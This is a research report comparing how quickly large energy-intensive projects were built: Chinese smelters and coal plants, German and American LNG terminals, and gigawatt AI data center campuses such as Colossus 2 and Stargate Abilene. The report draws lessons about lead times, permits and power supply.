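Inspectors approved two pots at the Hongtai smelter, another Yunnan project, in January 2021, 13 months after the province published the smelter's scheme in December 2019, according to AlCircle's *Yunnan Hongtai's aluminium electrolysis project passes verification, publicity period announced*. The company planned six long rows of pots and was opening them in stages, so the 13 months cover the time to a very small first output, not to full capacity.

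Many aluminium smelters needed their own power stations. Wood Mackenzie's *Carbon neutrality goal forces Chinese aluminium smelters away from captive coal power* reports that more than 80 percent of Chinese smelting capacity ran on coal power and producers used to choose sites where they could generate their own electricity, often building the power station before the smelter. The stations were on the scale of a large AI campus. Wood Mackenzie's *Xinjiang Shenhuo aluminium smelter* describes plans for a smelter producing 1.6 million tonnes a year, with 3,000 megawatts of generation, though by 2012 the government had approved only half the smelting capacity. Bloxsome (2012) reported that Tianshan, another Xinjiang producer, established its smelter in 2010 and two years later was planning a power station with ten 350-megawatt generators.

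Work on the power station often began first, so a smelter's construction time can understate how long the whole project took. Suppose an owner spends 30 months building a coal station and in month 10 starts a smelter that takes 20 months. Both are ready in month 30. The owner can truthfully say the smelter took 20 months, but a competitor without a power station would need 30 months to build both.

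Chinese companies have also built new smelters in Indonesia, in industrial parks that other Chinese companies had built to process nickel. Reuters (2026) attributes the rapid construction there to the power and transport already in place. One of these smelters, Hua Chin, opened in 2025 with a capacity of 480,000 tonnes, which needs about 700 megawatts.

### Tesla in Shanghai and a hospital in Wuhan

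Tesla's car factory in Shanghai is the Chinese project that Western readers know best.

| Date | Event | Time since groundbreaking |
|---|---|---|
| July 2018 | Tesla and the Shanghai government sign an agreement | – |
| October 2018 | Tesla pays 973 million yuan (about $140 million) for the right to use 86 hectares | – |
| 7 January 2019 | Tesla breaks ground | 0 |
| October 2019 | Trial production begins | 9 months |
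| 30 December 2019 | Tesla delivers the first 15 cars, to its own employees | Just under 12 months |
| January 2020 | Deliveries to the public begin | 12 months |

Shanghai offered Tesla a site in an industrial zone where no town or railway had to be moved. The city approved the work in stages, so crews could start on one part while officials reviewed the next. Chinese banks lent the money for construction. In return, Tesla had to invest about 14 billion yuan over five years and pay 2.2 billion yuan a year in taxes from the end of 2023, or give back the land.

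Tesla's Shanghai factory went from groundbreaking to first output in a year, which is quick, but Tesla was copying a car already in production in California and imported many of the parts for the first cars. The completion of the first 15 cars is weak evidence of how soon the factory reached full capacity. A car factory also draws far less than a gigawatt, so Tesla never had to wait for a power station.

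At the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, builders in Wuhan put up the Huoshenshan hospital, a temporary facility with about 1,000 beds, in ten days, from 23 January to 2 February 2020. Thousands of people worked around the clock, bolting together rooms that factories had made from standard parts on a concrete base. The designers adapted plans for a hospital that Beijing had built in a week during the 2003 SARS outbreak. A hospital of this size needs only a few megawatts, far less than a gigawatt-scale data center. Prefabrication can save months on a data center's halls, but it doesn't shorten the wait for large transformers, which are already built in factories and delayed there.

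### Where the speed comes from

Three advantages of Chinese builders depend on steady orders: standard designs, spare capacity at equipment makers and experienced crews. At the end of 2025, China had led the world in nuclear capacity under construction for 19 years running, according to *China's nuclear power capacity ranks 1st globally* (Zheng, 2026). A manufacturer that expects orders for another dozen reactors can afford to keep a forge and its workers ready. China is also expanding its own production of the main components to rely less on foreign suppliers, according to the Energy Information Administration. Coal plant builders have similarly steady work, with construction of another 83 gigawatts starting in 2025.

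Repetition also lowers costs. In *Why China's aluminum capex stays so low*, Wittbecker puts the cost of an expansion at Tianshan at about $1,556 per tonne of annual capacity. That is high for China, but the best projects outside China have cost $3,500 to $4,000 per tonne. Wanji's budget works out to about $1,100 per tonne.

Cheap land and credit explain part of the difference. The OECD's *Measuring distortions in international markets* found that government support appears to explain some of the growth in smelting capacity, and that this support was especially heavy in China and the Gulf states. State-owned banks provided most of the financial support for China's state-owned aluminum companies and also helped Hongqiao, a private company and the world's largest producer, according to SMM's *OECD finds global aluminum overcapacity to be a "real concern"*. The Metals Service Center Institute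 (2017) quotes a US government commission that listed interest-free loans and cheap state-owned land among the subsidies. The institute is an American trade group that was arguing a trade case, so it had an interest in making the support look large, but the OECD also found heavy support in China.

Local governments can assemble land quickly because the state owns urban land and officials can take over farmland for development. They can also issue permits quickly. An executive at Huadian, a state-owned power company, boasted of getting the permits for a 4,000-megawatt coal station within 63 days of taking over the project. Carbon Brief's *Why China is still building new coal* says that provinces favored coal plants partly because the plants were quick to approve, and built them to reassure national policymakers and support local industry, whether or not they would make money.

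Chinese officials use their powers over land, credit and permits in ordinary years, not only in emergencies, though the electricity shortages of 2021 and 2022 made them more willing to approve coal plants. Builders can add night shifts within days if enough workers are available, as in Wuhan, but round-the-clock work is expensive and tiring, and it shortens only the tasks that more labor can speed up.

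### Too many plants

Chinese coal plants ran at an average of about 51 percent of capacity over the past decade. In 2020 more than half were losing money, according to the Center for Global Sustainability (2020), yet developers had another 98 gigawatts under construction. Qin and colleagues calculate that if companies finish the 291 gigawatts now under construction or permitted, and coal generation stays level, average use will fall to about 42 percent of capacity. They expect 2026 to be another year in which many plants open.

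A coal plant that seldom runs can still be useful, since some have to stand ready for cold evenings when the wind drops. But Qin and colleagues, whose organizations favor a move away from coal, argue that the earlier shortages came from an inflexible grid rather than too few power stations. China also added about 74 gigawatts of energy storage in 2025, which can provide some of the same backup. Customers help pay for the idle plants. In Henan province, the owner of a one-gigawatt unit can receive 165 million yuan a year just for its capacity.

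The surplus coal capacity is useful to anyone who wants to connect a large load quickly. Carbon Brief notes that coal generation could rise substantially without any new plants. Wherever the lines can deliver the electricity, a Chinese data center may therefore be able to draw on existing power stations, as the Portsmouth plant did for its first five months.

Aluminium smelters multiplied so quickly that in 2017 the government capped national capacity at 45 million tonnes a year. By the end of that year it had halted 11.6 million tonnes of capacity that it considered illegal or in breach of its rules, according to Reuters. At full output, the halted smelters would have drawn about 17 gigawatts. Since then, a company that wants to build a new smelter has had to close an old one of the same capacity. The growth in smelting also increased pollution. Based on Wood Mackenzie's average for coal-powered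 smelting, a one-gigawatt smelter emits more than 8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year.

Construction has also displaced residents. *Does Infrastructure Investment Lead to Economic Growth or Economic Fragility?* calls China's approach to taking land and resettling people heavy-handed. Among power stations, the Three Gorges Dam displaced the most people, more than a million. Although the government had the power to move them, the project still took about 18 years, from the start of construction in 1994 until the last of the main turbines started in 2012.

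### The Fengcheng collapse

In 2016 an accident occurred during construction of a 165-meter concrete cooling tower for an extension to the Fengcheng coal station in Jiangxi province. *Safety Risk Estimation of Construction Project Based on Energy Transfer Model* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2022) reconstructs it mainly from the official investigation. Coal prices were rising and local officials wanted results. The builders planned to reach the top of the tower by the end of the year and cut the schedule from 212 days to 110. Neither the builder, the general contractor nor the supervising company assessed the risks of the shorter schedule or added safety measures.

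Workers raised the tower wall one ring at a time, pouring concrete into a mold, letting it harden, then removing the mold and using the ring to support the work above. By late November they had poured 52 rings and reached 76.7 meters. At that height per ring, the whole tower needed about 110. The original schedule allowed nearly two days per ring, but the new schedule allowed only one day. The temperature had also just dropped sharply, and concrete hardens more slowly in the cold.

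On the morning of 24 November, 70 people were working on platforms around the top of the wall and 19 at the bottom. The crew removed a mold too early, and at 7:33 the concrete at the 50th ring gave way. The wall above it fell with the platforms, and the debris brought down a bridge inside the tower. The collapse lasted 24 seconds and killed 73 people.

Investigators of the fatal collapse at the Fengcheng power plant blamed the builder for removing the molds improperly and the contractor for failing to stop it. China Daily's *Investigation finds fault in fatal collapse* (2017) reports that 31 people faced criminal measures, 47 officials were disciplined and the builder lost its license. China Labour Bulletin's *第十一期 第1/6个案例:江西丰城发电厂事故73人死亡* (2020) reports that a court later found that the owner, contractor, supervisor and builder had together launched a "100 days" hard-work campaign that markedly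 shortened the schedule.

The short schedule did not make the collapse inevitable, because the crew could have tested the concrete and waited another day. But waiting would have broken the plan that all four companies had agreed to, and the people paid to check the work had joined the campaign to speed it up. Hanford was also built in a hurry, but its death rate was less than a third of the industry average, so building fast need not kill workers if somebody on site has the authority to stop work.

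### Can other countries copy it?

One view is that any country could build as fast as China if its government chose to. Much of the Chinese advantage comes from decisions about land, permits and loans, which a legislature can change. Tesla, an American company, built its Shanghai factory within months of getting the land. The United States also built war plants and the Portsmouth complex quickly, under very different laws.

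The other view is that the speed comes from a supply base that took decades to build. Wittbecker points out that Western companies have built few smelters in the past 20 years and now depend on expensive engineering firms for expertise. A new law could give such a company a site and a permit in two months, but the company would still have to find people who had built a smelter before.

Projects abroad help show whether Chinese politics or the supply base better explains the speed, because Chinese companies work under another government's laws there. If politics were the main cause, they should build more slowly abroad. The Energy Information Administration's range of five to seven years covers reactors that Chinese firms built both inside and outside China, and the Indonesian smelters also went up quickly. The AP1000 and EPR reactors were slow to build even with Chinese officials in charge,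 but their designs were unfamiliar. Both comparisons favor the supply base, though Chinese state banks often finance the foreign projects too, and host governments tend to help projects they want.

A country without such a base might hire Chinese companies, as Indonesia did, if it is willing to depend on them and on Chinese equipment. Building its own base would take much longer. Chinese smelters took 24 years to grow from 2 million tonnes to 43 million, and their suppliers had new orders throughout.

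## Liquefied natural gas terminals, 2019–2026

Germany had no terminal for importing liquefied natural gas (LNG) when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. It opened its first less than ten months later, helped by a law that waived environmental assessments and limited court challenges. The American company Venture Global built much larger terminals quickly in Louisiana without an emergency law, though the first did not begin commercial operation until more than three years after it started producing LNG.

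### Import and export terminals

Natural gas becomes liquid at about −162°C and shrinks to about a six-hundredth of its volume, so ships can carry it across oceans. An export terminal cleans the gas and chills it in production lines called trains. Each train works like a large refrigerator, and gas turbines or electric motors drive its compressors. A terminal that uses electric motors can need hundreds of megawatts of electricity.

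An import terminal only has to warm the liquid back into gas, usually with heat from seawater. The equipment fits on a ship, known as a floating storage and regasification unit. The ship moors at a jetty, takes LNG from visiting tankers and sends gas ashore through a pipe. Besides the ship, the terminal needs only the jetty, some piping and a pipeline to the gas network.

Import terminals handle a great deal of energy but consume little of it. Germany's state-owned operator supplied 79 terawatt-hours of gas through three floating terminals in 2025, according to Deutsche Energy Terminal's *DET Increases Contribution to Security of Supply by More Than One Third* (2026). The average flow was:

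79,000 gigawatt-hours ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 9 gigawatts

That is the energy in the fuel, which the import terminals only pass on. These terminals are useful evidence about permits and marine construction, but export terminals are more like a data center because they need a large power supply on site.

### Wilhelmshaven in 293 days

Three days after the invasion, Chancellor Olaf Scholz told parliament that Germany would build terminals at Wilhelmshaven and Brunsbüttel (German History in Documents and Images). The other dates below come mainly from the companies, a court judgment and the jetty's June 2022 construction schedule, published by the state water agency, NLWKN (2022).

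| Date in 2022 | Event at Wilhelmshaven | Days since announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Scholz announces the terminals | 0 |
| 29 April | The pipeline's builder applies for approval | 61 |
| 5 May | Crews drive the first pile for the jetty | 67 |
| 1 June | The LNG Acceleration Act takes effect | 94 |
| 9 June | The main pile-driving begins | 102 |
| July | The government charters the ship | – |
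| 19 August | The state approves the pipeline | 173 |
| 15 November | Builders complete the jetty | 261 |
| 15 December | The ship arrives | 291 |
| 17 December | Scholz opens the terminal | 293 |

The often-quoted 194 days is the construction time of the Wilhelmshaven jetty alone. Niedersachsen Ports, the state-owned company that built the jetty, counts from the first pile on 5 May in its announcement *Wilhelmshaven*. The 194th day after that is 15 November, the completion date in Maritime Professional's *Germany Completes Construction of Floating LNG Terminal* (2022). On that day there was no ship at the jetty, and crews were still working on the pipeline. Some reports, including Energy Connects' *Germany launches first new floating LNG terminal in record time*, apply the figure to the whole terminal.

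At the opening, Scholz gave another short figure, less than 200 days from planning to commissioning, according to the German Federal Chancellor's *Liquefied natural gas (LNG) terminal opens in Wilhelmshaven*. He may have counted from the day the LNG Acceleration Act took effect, 199 days before the opening, but crews had already been on site for almost a month by that day. In OGE's *First German LNG Terminal to Open in Wilhelmshaven* (2022), the three companies that built the terminal give a total of ten months, which fits the dates much better. They expected the first gas to flow before Christmas, and regular operation began in the new year.

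Builders saved time with methods also used at the wartime plants. They planned to use a contract that repaid the contractor's costs within a budget. The first steel pipes for the foundations were due from Lithuania on 28 April, six days before the contract award. Engineers began designing the foundations on 2 May, three days before the first pile, and were due to start on the steelwork only on 9 June, the day the main pile-driving began. A contractor cast nine concrete sections off site, each weighing 160 to 380 tonnes, and a pontoon brought them to the site.

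The first pile was partly ceremonial. Crews spent most of the next five weeks testing the seabed and bringing in equipment. The main work then stayed close to schedule. In June the builders expected to fit the last mooring hooks on 10 November, and they finished five days late.

The same schedule had the pipeline and the equipment on top of the jetty finishing in early January 2023, after the jetty itself. Building the jetty faster would have helped the crews who installed that equipment, but the terminal still could not have opened until the pipeline was finished.

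### What Germany already had

The German government leased the *Höegh Esperanza*, a ship built in 2018, from a Norwegian shipping company, according to IENE's *Germany Inaugurates First New LNG Terminal*. The ship was the most complicated part of the terminal, and a shipyard would have needed years to build a new one. Egypt similarly saved time at Attaka by using turbines that were probably in stock.

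Germany also had a suitable site. A chemical company's cargo pier already reached deep water, so the builders could refurbish it and add a berth instead of starting from the shore. Niedersachsen Ports and the energy company Uniper had studied building a terminal there before the government chose the site. The gas network and a large underground gas store were 26 kilometers away at Etzel, and the pipeline company OGE laid a pipe to them in about five months.

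The remaining job was small compared with building a power station or an enrichment plant. Only 30 to 40 people worked on the jetty at a time, and about 1,000 took part in the whole project, whereas Hanford had 45,000 workers at its peak.

### What the LNG Acceleration Act changed

Germany's law to speed up the use of liquefied natural gas, the *Gesetz zur Beschleunigung des Einsatzes verflüssigten Erdgases* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 2022), applied only to a list of named sites.

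| Step | Rule under the act |
|---|---|
| Environmental impact assessment | Waived for floating terminals, their pipelines and port works if faster approval could help avert a gas crisis |
| Public inspection of plans | One week for most projects, usually a month |
| Public objections | Accepted until one week after the inspection period |
| Public hearing | Held only if officials think it necessary |
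| Start of work | Possible before the application is complete and before the public has commented |
| Measures to offset damage to nature | Officials may set them up to two years after approval |
| Public contracts | Officials may negotiate with a single company if no other can do the job in time |
| Lawsuits | Do not stop work automatically, and go straight to the highest administrative court |

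Officials using the waiver still had to apply the other technical and environmental rules. Before approving a project without an assessment, they had to inform the European Commission and make the draft decision, the main documents and their reasons public for four days. Terminals on land still needed a full assessment. Most of the emergency rules expired in June 2025, and all the terminals must stop handling LNG by the end of 2043.

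OGE applied for approval of the pipeline on 29 April 2022. Officials intended to carry out an environmental assessment but dropped the plan when the law took effect, and they approved the pipeline on 19 August, less than four months after the application. The pipeline was among the last parts to be finished, so the time saved probably brought the opening forward. A full assessment might well have delayed the opening until after the winter.

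The law did less to speed up the jetty, because the state agency had already allowed work to start there at the end of April, a month before the law took effect. Existing rules therefore gave officials some freedom to act quickly.

### Stade, with the same law and a four-year wait

The law also listed a terminal at Stade, on the river Elbe. When Wilhelmshaven opened, the government expected Stade to follow within weeks or months. It opened almost four years later, on 16 November 2026, according to LNG Industry's *DET commissions fourth LNG terminal*.

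The delay at Stade seems to have come mostly from a breakdown between the state-owned operator and its contractor, rather than from permits. Emergency powers got Stade an early permit, and the government had already leased the scarce equipment. LNG Prime reports that the ship for the terminal arrived in March 2024. The operator then ended its contract with the company developing the site and took over the work itself. In the meantime it sublet the ship, which went to Jordan. The terminal opened 32 months after the ship first arrived.

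At the Stade opening, the economy minister said Germany had commissioned four terminals in less than four years. That period starts at the opening of the first terminal; counting from Scholz's announcement, the four took almost four years and nine months.

### Challenges in court

An environmental group sued over the Wilhelmshaven pipeline in September 2022. It wanted the pipeline to carry only hydrogen made with renewable electricity, or fuels derived from it, from 2033 at the latest, but it did not ask the court to stop construction. It argued that officials had failed to consider the carbon dioxide released by burning the gas, which it put at no less than 45 million tonnes a year.

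Germany's highest administrative court, the Bundesverwaltungsgericht, rejected the suit in June 2023. *Planfeststellung einer LNG-Anbindungsleitung* (2023) held that officials deciding on a pipeline need not consider the emissions from later burning the gas. It also held that the waiver complied with European law, which lets governments exempt particular projects in exceptional cases. Some legal scholars had objected that the act exempted a whole category of projects, but the judges disagreed because the act named each site and officials still had to check that each project would help avert a crisis.

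By then the terminal had been open for six months. A victory for the group could still have changed how long the pipeline carried natural gas, but Germany had already built it. Opponents of a project usually have the most influence before construction starts, and the act greatly shortened that period.

A second suit concerned wastewater from the *Höegh Esperanza*, which uses chlorine to keep marine life from growing in its seawater pipes. The government got the ship in time partly by accepting the equipment already on board. The Bundesverwaltungsgericht (2024) again ruled against the plaintiffs. Deutsche Umwelthilfe, an environmental group that opposes the terminals, complained in July 2026 that the ship still discharged chlorine. The group said that no other German LNG site does so and that a parliamentary committee had provided money for a refit in March 2023.

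### What the import terminals cost and how much Germany used them

Ships were expensive in 2022 because several European countries wanted them at once. The European Commission's *Authorisation for State aid pursuant to Articles 107 and 108* (2025) allowed Germany to give the state-owned operator up to €4.96 billion. GIIGNL (2025), an association of LNG importers, puts the expected aid at about €4.06 billion, or roughly €1 billion for each of the four terminals. The aid covers the losses the operator expects before the charters end.

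A private competitor, Deutsche ReGas, went to court in January 2026 to overturn the approval, Offshore Energy reports. ReGas built its terminals at Lubmin and Mukran on the Baltic coast without state aid. It argues that subsidized rivals distort competition and make the gas supply less secure. ReGas has a commercial interest in winning, but its unsubsidized terminals suggest that the government did not have to pay for all of the new capacity.

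Germany has used the terminals more than Egypt used its surplus power stations. The state-owned ones supplied 59 terawatt-hours in both 2023 and 2024. In 2025 they ran at about 65 percent of capacity on average, more than 10 percentage points above the European average. In the first quarter of 2026 they supplied more than 25 terawatt-hours, a record, according to *LNG Infrastructure Delivers*, a report by the trade association Die Gas- und Wasserstoffwirtschaft.

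Even so, Germany's LNG terminals together supplied only 106 terawatt-hours of gas in 2025, or 10.3 percent of imports, according to the energy regulator, Bundesnetzagentur (2026). Norway supplied 44 percent, and Germany exported twice as much gas as the terminals brought in. Gas consumption was about 13.5 percent below its 2018–2021 average. This drop has helped more than any single terminal, since the builders expected Wilhelmshaven to cover about 6 percent of the country's needs.

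Building the terminals may still have been reasonable, because in 2022 nobody knew how cold the next winters would be or how much gas Norway could spare. The subsidy can be seen as the price of insurance against a shortage, bought in a hurry while other buyers were competing for the same ships.

### Venture Global's factory-built trains

Venture Global's Calcasieu Pass terminal, on the coast of Louisiana, can export 10 million tonnes of LNG a year. The company committed the money to build it in August 2019 and produced the first LNG in January 2022. Argus Media puts the interval at 29 months, compared with an industry average of four to five years. The first cargo left on 1 March 2022, less than a week after Russia invaded Ukraine.

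Most large export terminals have a few big liquefaction trains that crews assemble on site. Calcasieu Pass has 18 small ones, in nine pairs, which Venture Global describes as mid-scale and modular. Baker Hughes, an equipment maker, built them in Italy and shipped them across the Atlantic nearly complete. Factory workers could assemble trains while crews in Louisiana prepared the ground. Hurricanes and shortages of local welders also had less effect on factory work.

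Small trains also make first output come earlier because each is a small share of the plant. Each Calcasieu Pass train has about 6 percent of the plant's capacity, so the company could announce its first LNG while most of the plant was unfinished. At a terminal with three large trains, the first one provides a third of the total. The 29 months to first LNG therefore exaggerate the advantage of Calcasieu Pass over conventional terminals, though an owner that can sell the early output does earn money from it.

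The liquefaction trains at Venture Global's first terminal run on electric motors, so the site needed its own gas-fired power station of about 720 megawatts, including some reserve capacity. That is somewhat less than the Wanji aluminium smelter will draw. The company's second terminal, Plaquemines, is twice the size and was designed with about 1,440 megawatts. Both private projects built a power supply on the scale of a large data center campus to avoid depending on the local grid.

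| Terminal | Annual capacity | Final investment decision | First LNG | Commercial operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calcasieu Pass | 10 million tonnes | August 2019 | January 2022 (29 months) | April 2025 (68 months) |
| Plaquemines, first phase | About 13 million tonnes | May 2022 | December 2024 (31 months) | Late 2026 (planned in 2025) |
| Golden Pass | About 18 million tonnes | February 2019 | None by the end of 2025 (82 months) | – |

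Plaquemines used the same kind of train, again in pairs, and took about as long to produce its first LNG. As with France's reactors, repetition did not shorten the time to first output. But Plaquemines was larger, and Venture Global kept to nearly the same pace despite the supply shortages that followed the pandemic.

Measuring from the final investment decision also leaves out the years spent on approval and preparation. Venture Global applied to build Calcasieu Pass in September 2015, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which approves American LNG terminals, approved it in February 2019. The terminal produced its first LNG 76 months after the application, and more than half of that time passed before approval. Plaquemines was approved in September 2019, well over two years before the company made its final investment decision. That uncounted time allowed the company to sign up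 customers, line up lenders and prepare orders.

### When was Calcasieu Pass finished?

Calcasieu Pass began commercial operation on 15 April 2025, about 38 months after production started, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Venture Global begins commercial operations at Calcasieu Pass* (2025). The plant exported hundreds of cargoes during that period, while Venture Global regarded it as still being tested and repaired.

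Venture Global blamed two hurricanes, the pandemic and manufacturing faults, especially faults in the power station's heat recovery steam generators, the boilers that make it a combined-cycle plant. The factory-built trains were producing LNG while the company was still repairing its power supply. An owner who builds a power station to avoid waiting for the grid risks the station being the least reliable part of the site.

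The customers suspected that Venture Global was delaying commercial operation to make more money. Shell, BP and others had signed long-term contracts at prices agreed before the energy crisis, but they could claim their cargoes only once commercial operation began. Until then, Venture Global could sell the LNG to anyone, and prices in 2022 were far above those in the contracts.

Suppose a cargo contains 3.5 million units of gas, the contract price is $8 a unit and the market price is $18. By selling on the open market, the company earns an extra:

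3.5 million × ($18 − $8) = $35 million

A hundred such cargoes would bring in an extra $3.5 billion. A company in this position has little reason to hurry the last repairs, even if the faults are real.

According to Argus Media, however, the project's debt terms would have let certain investors take control if commercial operation had not begun by mid-April 2025. The company began commercial operation on the last possible day, so the debt terms may have influenced the timing as much as the condition of the boilers did.

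Several customers took Venture Global to arbitration, and the first decisions conflicted on whether it should have declared the plant commercially operational sooner. In August 2025 a tribunal rejected Shell's claim. In October another tribunal found that the company had broken its contract with BP by failing to declare commercial operation in time, and left damages for a later hearing. The contracts may have differed, but the proceedings were confidential.

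The 68 months are therefore an upper limit on how long Calcasieu Pass took to reach full capacity. The plant was probably producing close to its design output well before April 2025, though perhaps not reliably. A fair summary would give both dates and place the true finish somewhere between them.

### Golden Pass and the contractor that failed

Golden Pass, across the state line in Texas, had not produced any LNG by the end of 2025, although its owners had planned to start production in 2024. They approved the project in February 2019, six months before Calcasieu Pass was approved. It should have been the easier project, because its owners, QatarEnergy and ExxonMobil, are among the richest energy companies in the world and were converting an import terminal that already had a jetty, storage tanks and pipelines.

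The owners hired three contractors, Zachry, McDermott and Chiyoda, to build three large trains on site for a largely fixed price. Costs rose sharply during the pandemic and after the invasion of Ukraine. Zachry, a family-owned Texas company, could not absorb its share of the increase and failed to agree with the owners on who should pay. It filed for bankruptcy in May 2024, 63 months after the investment decision, and used the proceedings to leave the project. McDermott became the lead contractor only after it and Chiyoda had agreed on new terms with the owners.

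Golden Pass was already late when Zachry filed for bankruptcy, so the bankruptcy does not explain the whole delay. Assembling large trains on site requires many skilled workers for years, and several Gulf Coast terminals were competing for them. The fixed-price contract made the delay worse, because it protected the owners only as long as their contractor could afford the losses. Under the cost-plus contracts of the Second World War, the government paid when prices rose, and the builders kept working.

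## Gigawatt data centers built without emergency powers, 2024–2026

Like Venture Global's terminals, the first gigawatt data centers were private projects built without an emergency law. Three American campuses passed a gigawatt of facility power in 2026. The fastest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, probably reached that level 14 to 18 months after construction began. An emergency program would therefore have to build faster than these companies already do.

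### Estimating power from satellite images

Companies seldom publish how much electricity a campus can draw, so Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates this from satellite images, permits and company statements. Low-resolution images, available about every three days in clear weather, show when crews clear the land and finish the roofs. Sharper images, available less often, show the cooling equipment, which must be able to remove about as much heat as the campus draws in power.

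1. Analysts count the cooling units and measure their fans.
2. They estimate how much heat each unit can remove, using the specifications of hundreds of products.
3. They convert the total into IT power, allowing for the heat from lighting and power supplies.
4. They multiply IT power by about 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, or by 1.4 for other owners, to get facility power.

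Analysts estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling at a Google site in Omaha from its seven cooling towers with two large fans each, almost exactly the figure in the permit. The method fails if analysts misidentify the equipment. They once estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin, far too much for its size, because they mistook its air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

Real cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate, depending on how fast the fans run. The estimates have been 77 to 118 percent of figures based on other evidence, such as the number of chips on site. But Epoch AI adjusted its model to fit some of that evidence, so the match is weaker support for the estimates than it appears.

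The dates are uncertain too. If a company fits out a building in 90 days instead of the 150 that Epoch AI assumes, the estimated date is two months too late. New permits and sharp images also become available only at intervals, so a campus may already have 1.2 or 1.5 gigawatts when analysts first record it as above one gigawatt. An error of a few months matters much more for a one-year project than for a three-year one.

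### What happened to the five forecasts

In November 2025 Epoch AI expected five American campuses to pass a gigawatt of facility power between January and July 2026. Its range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to a gigawatt was therefore based largely on forecasts. The table compares these forecasts with Epoch AI's estimates a year later, converted to facility power with the ratios above.

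| Campus | Forecast date for 1 GW | IT power, late November 2026 | Facility power | Likely date for 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon, for Anthropic) | January 2026 | 1,037 MW | 1,240 MW | March to June 2026 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee (SpaceX) | February 2026 | 1,246 MW | 1,740 MW | April to August 2026 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia (Microsoft) | March 2026 | 636 MW | 760 MW | Not yet |
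| Prometheus, Ohio (Meta) | May 2026 | 676 MW | 810 MW | Not yet |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas (Oracle, for OpenAI) | July 2026 | 824 MW | 1,150 MW | May to November 2026 |

Three campuses reached one gigawatt, at least two of them later than forecast. The forecasts were made only two to eight months ahead, when construction was already well advanced.

The likely dates come from Epoch AI's record of each campus's computing capacity, assuming that power rose in proportion. New Carlisle had about 84 percent of its present computing capacity in late March, which corresponds to about 1.05 gigawatts. That is so close to one gigawatt that the campus may not have reached it until June, when Epoch AI expected the next increase.

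Musk announced on 17 January that Colossus 2 was the world's first gigawatt training cluster, but satellite images showed only about 350 megawatts of cooling, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. In February, the gas turbines that supply it could produce only about 495 megawatts. Colossus 2 was at about 670 megawatts in early April and 1.3 gigawatts by August.

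The first estimate of the Microsoft site's power was probably too high, so its shortfall may not be a delay. Epoch AI had called the site borderline from the start, and by November the site had slightly more computing capacity than the June data had projected. Meta does appear to be behind schedule. According to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026), Epoch AI expected in January 2026 that Prometheus would exceed 1,360 megawatts by late that year. Even with the higher ratio of 1.4, both campuses would be under a gigawatt.

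For most of November, New Carlisle ranked first and Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI later updated this to 1,246 megawatts. At a ratio of 1.4 between facility power and IT power, the older figure converts to about 1.3 gigawatts, which matches the generating capacity that Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* counts for the site. The newer figure converts to about 1.7 gigawatts, so either SpaceX has added generators since that count or the ratio is too high for this campus. At a ratio of 1.2, the campus would still draw about 1.5 gigawatts.

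### How long they took

The shortest lead time in Epoch AI's range, 12 months for Colossus 2, was xAI's own projection. The forecast finish was February 2026, so construction must have begun around February 2025. Reaching a gigawatt between April and August 2026 makes the actual lead time 14 to 18 months. That is still much shorter than at the Portsmouth enrichment plant, which the AEC expected to need a gigawatt a little over 34 months after groundbreaking.

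However, Colossus 2 had a head start because xAI converted existing buildings for much of it. xAI, Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, had also fitted out a closed appliance factory for the first Colossus in 122 days, according to Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*. Prometheus's starting date is even less clear, because Meta began a conventional data center there in 2017 and changed the plan to AI in early 2025.

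Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes the largest sites as going from empty land to operation in under two years, but that is the time to first output rather than to a gigawatt. Its database also leaves out planned sites that have not started construction or seem unlikely to be finished, so the range has some of the selection bias of a list of famous projects.

The research firm Sightline Climate found that more than a quarter of the 110 data centers due to open in 2025 were delayed, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Hiar's *Data center construction delays grow* (2026) reports that the firm expected 30 to 50 percent of the 140 projects due in 2026 to be late because of limited power, local opposition and shortages of grid equipment. SynMax, which analyzes satellite images, estimated that 40 percent of AI data center projects were at risk of missing their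 dates by more than three months, though the companies disputed this, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*. Even the highest of these figures is well below the 76 percent of fuel-burning power stations that finished late in Flyvbjerg and Budzier's sample. But they measured delays from the decision to build, while a list of data centers due within a year may include some that have already been postponed.

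### Thirty-two halls at Abilene

Stargate Abilene is the best documented of the three campuses because its builders described their methods in ENR's *Project Team Pushes Limits on Abilene Data Center Job*. The developer, Crusoe, brought together about 25 designers and contractors in March 2024, and crews broke ground that summer. Crusoe first wanted two buildings, but six months into the job it asked for eight.

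Each building has four data halls around a central utility hall, and each data hall can supply up to 25 megawatts to its computers. A hall takes about 10 months from the start of work until it has power. The whole campus has 32 halls, which would take almost 27 years if crews built them one at a time:

32 halls × 10 months = 320 months

Epoch AI's figures imply that all eight buildings were running by early November 2026, about 28 months after groundbreaking. Crews must have had an average of about 11 halls under construction at once (320 hall-months ÷ 28 months). Siemens and its partners also built several generating blocks at once in Egypt.

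Crews moved between halls in a pattern the builders call hopscotching. The crew that finishes hall A goes to hall C, while the crew from hall B goes to hall D, so each crew repeats the same job in an almost identical hall. The outer walls needed only four types of prefabricated panel. Crews installed 15 to 20 panels a day and enclosed each of the first two buildings in less than eight weeks.

The builders also overlapped design and construction. Structural engineers had two weeks to produce drawings good enough for ordering steel and less than six weeks to finish the details. The first steel reached the site within three months. This was less risky than at Y-12, since a steel-framed hall is a familiar structure. Still, when the builders had to swap some equipment late in the project, 84 office staff worked on the changes to cut a possible delay from 154 days to 28.

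A local substation could provide only 200 megawatts, so Crusoe added a 340-megawatt gas plant to supply the growing campus. The team was designing the plant and ordering turbines within weeks. The builders expected a peak of nearly 5,000 workers, compared with 22,500 at Portsmouth.

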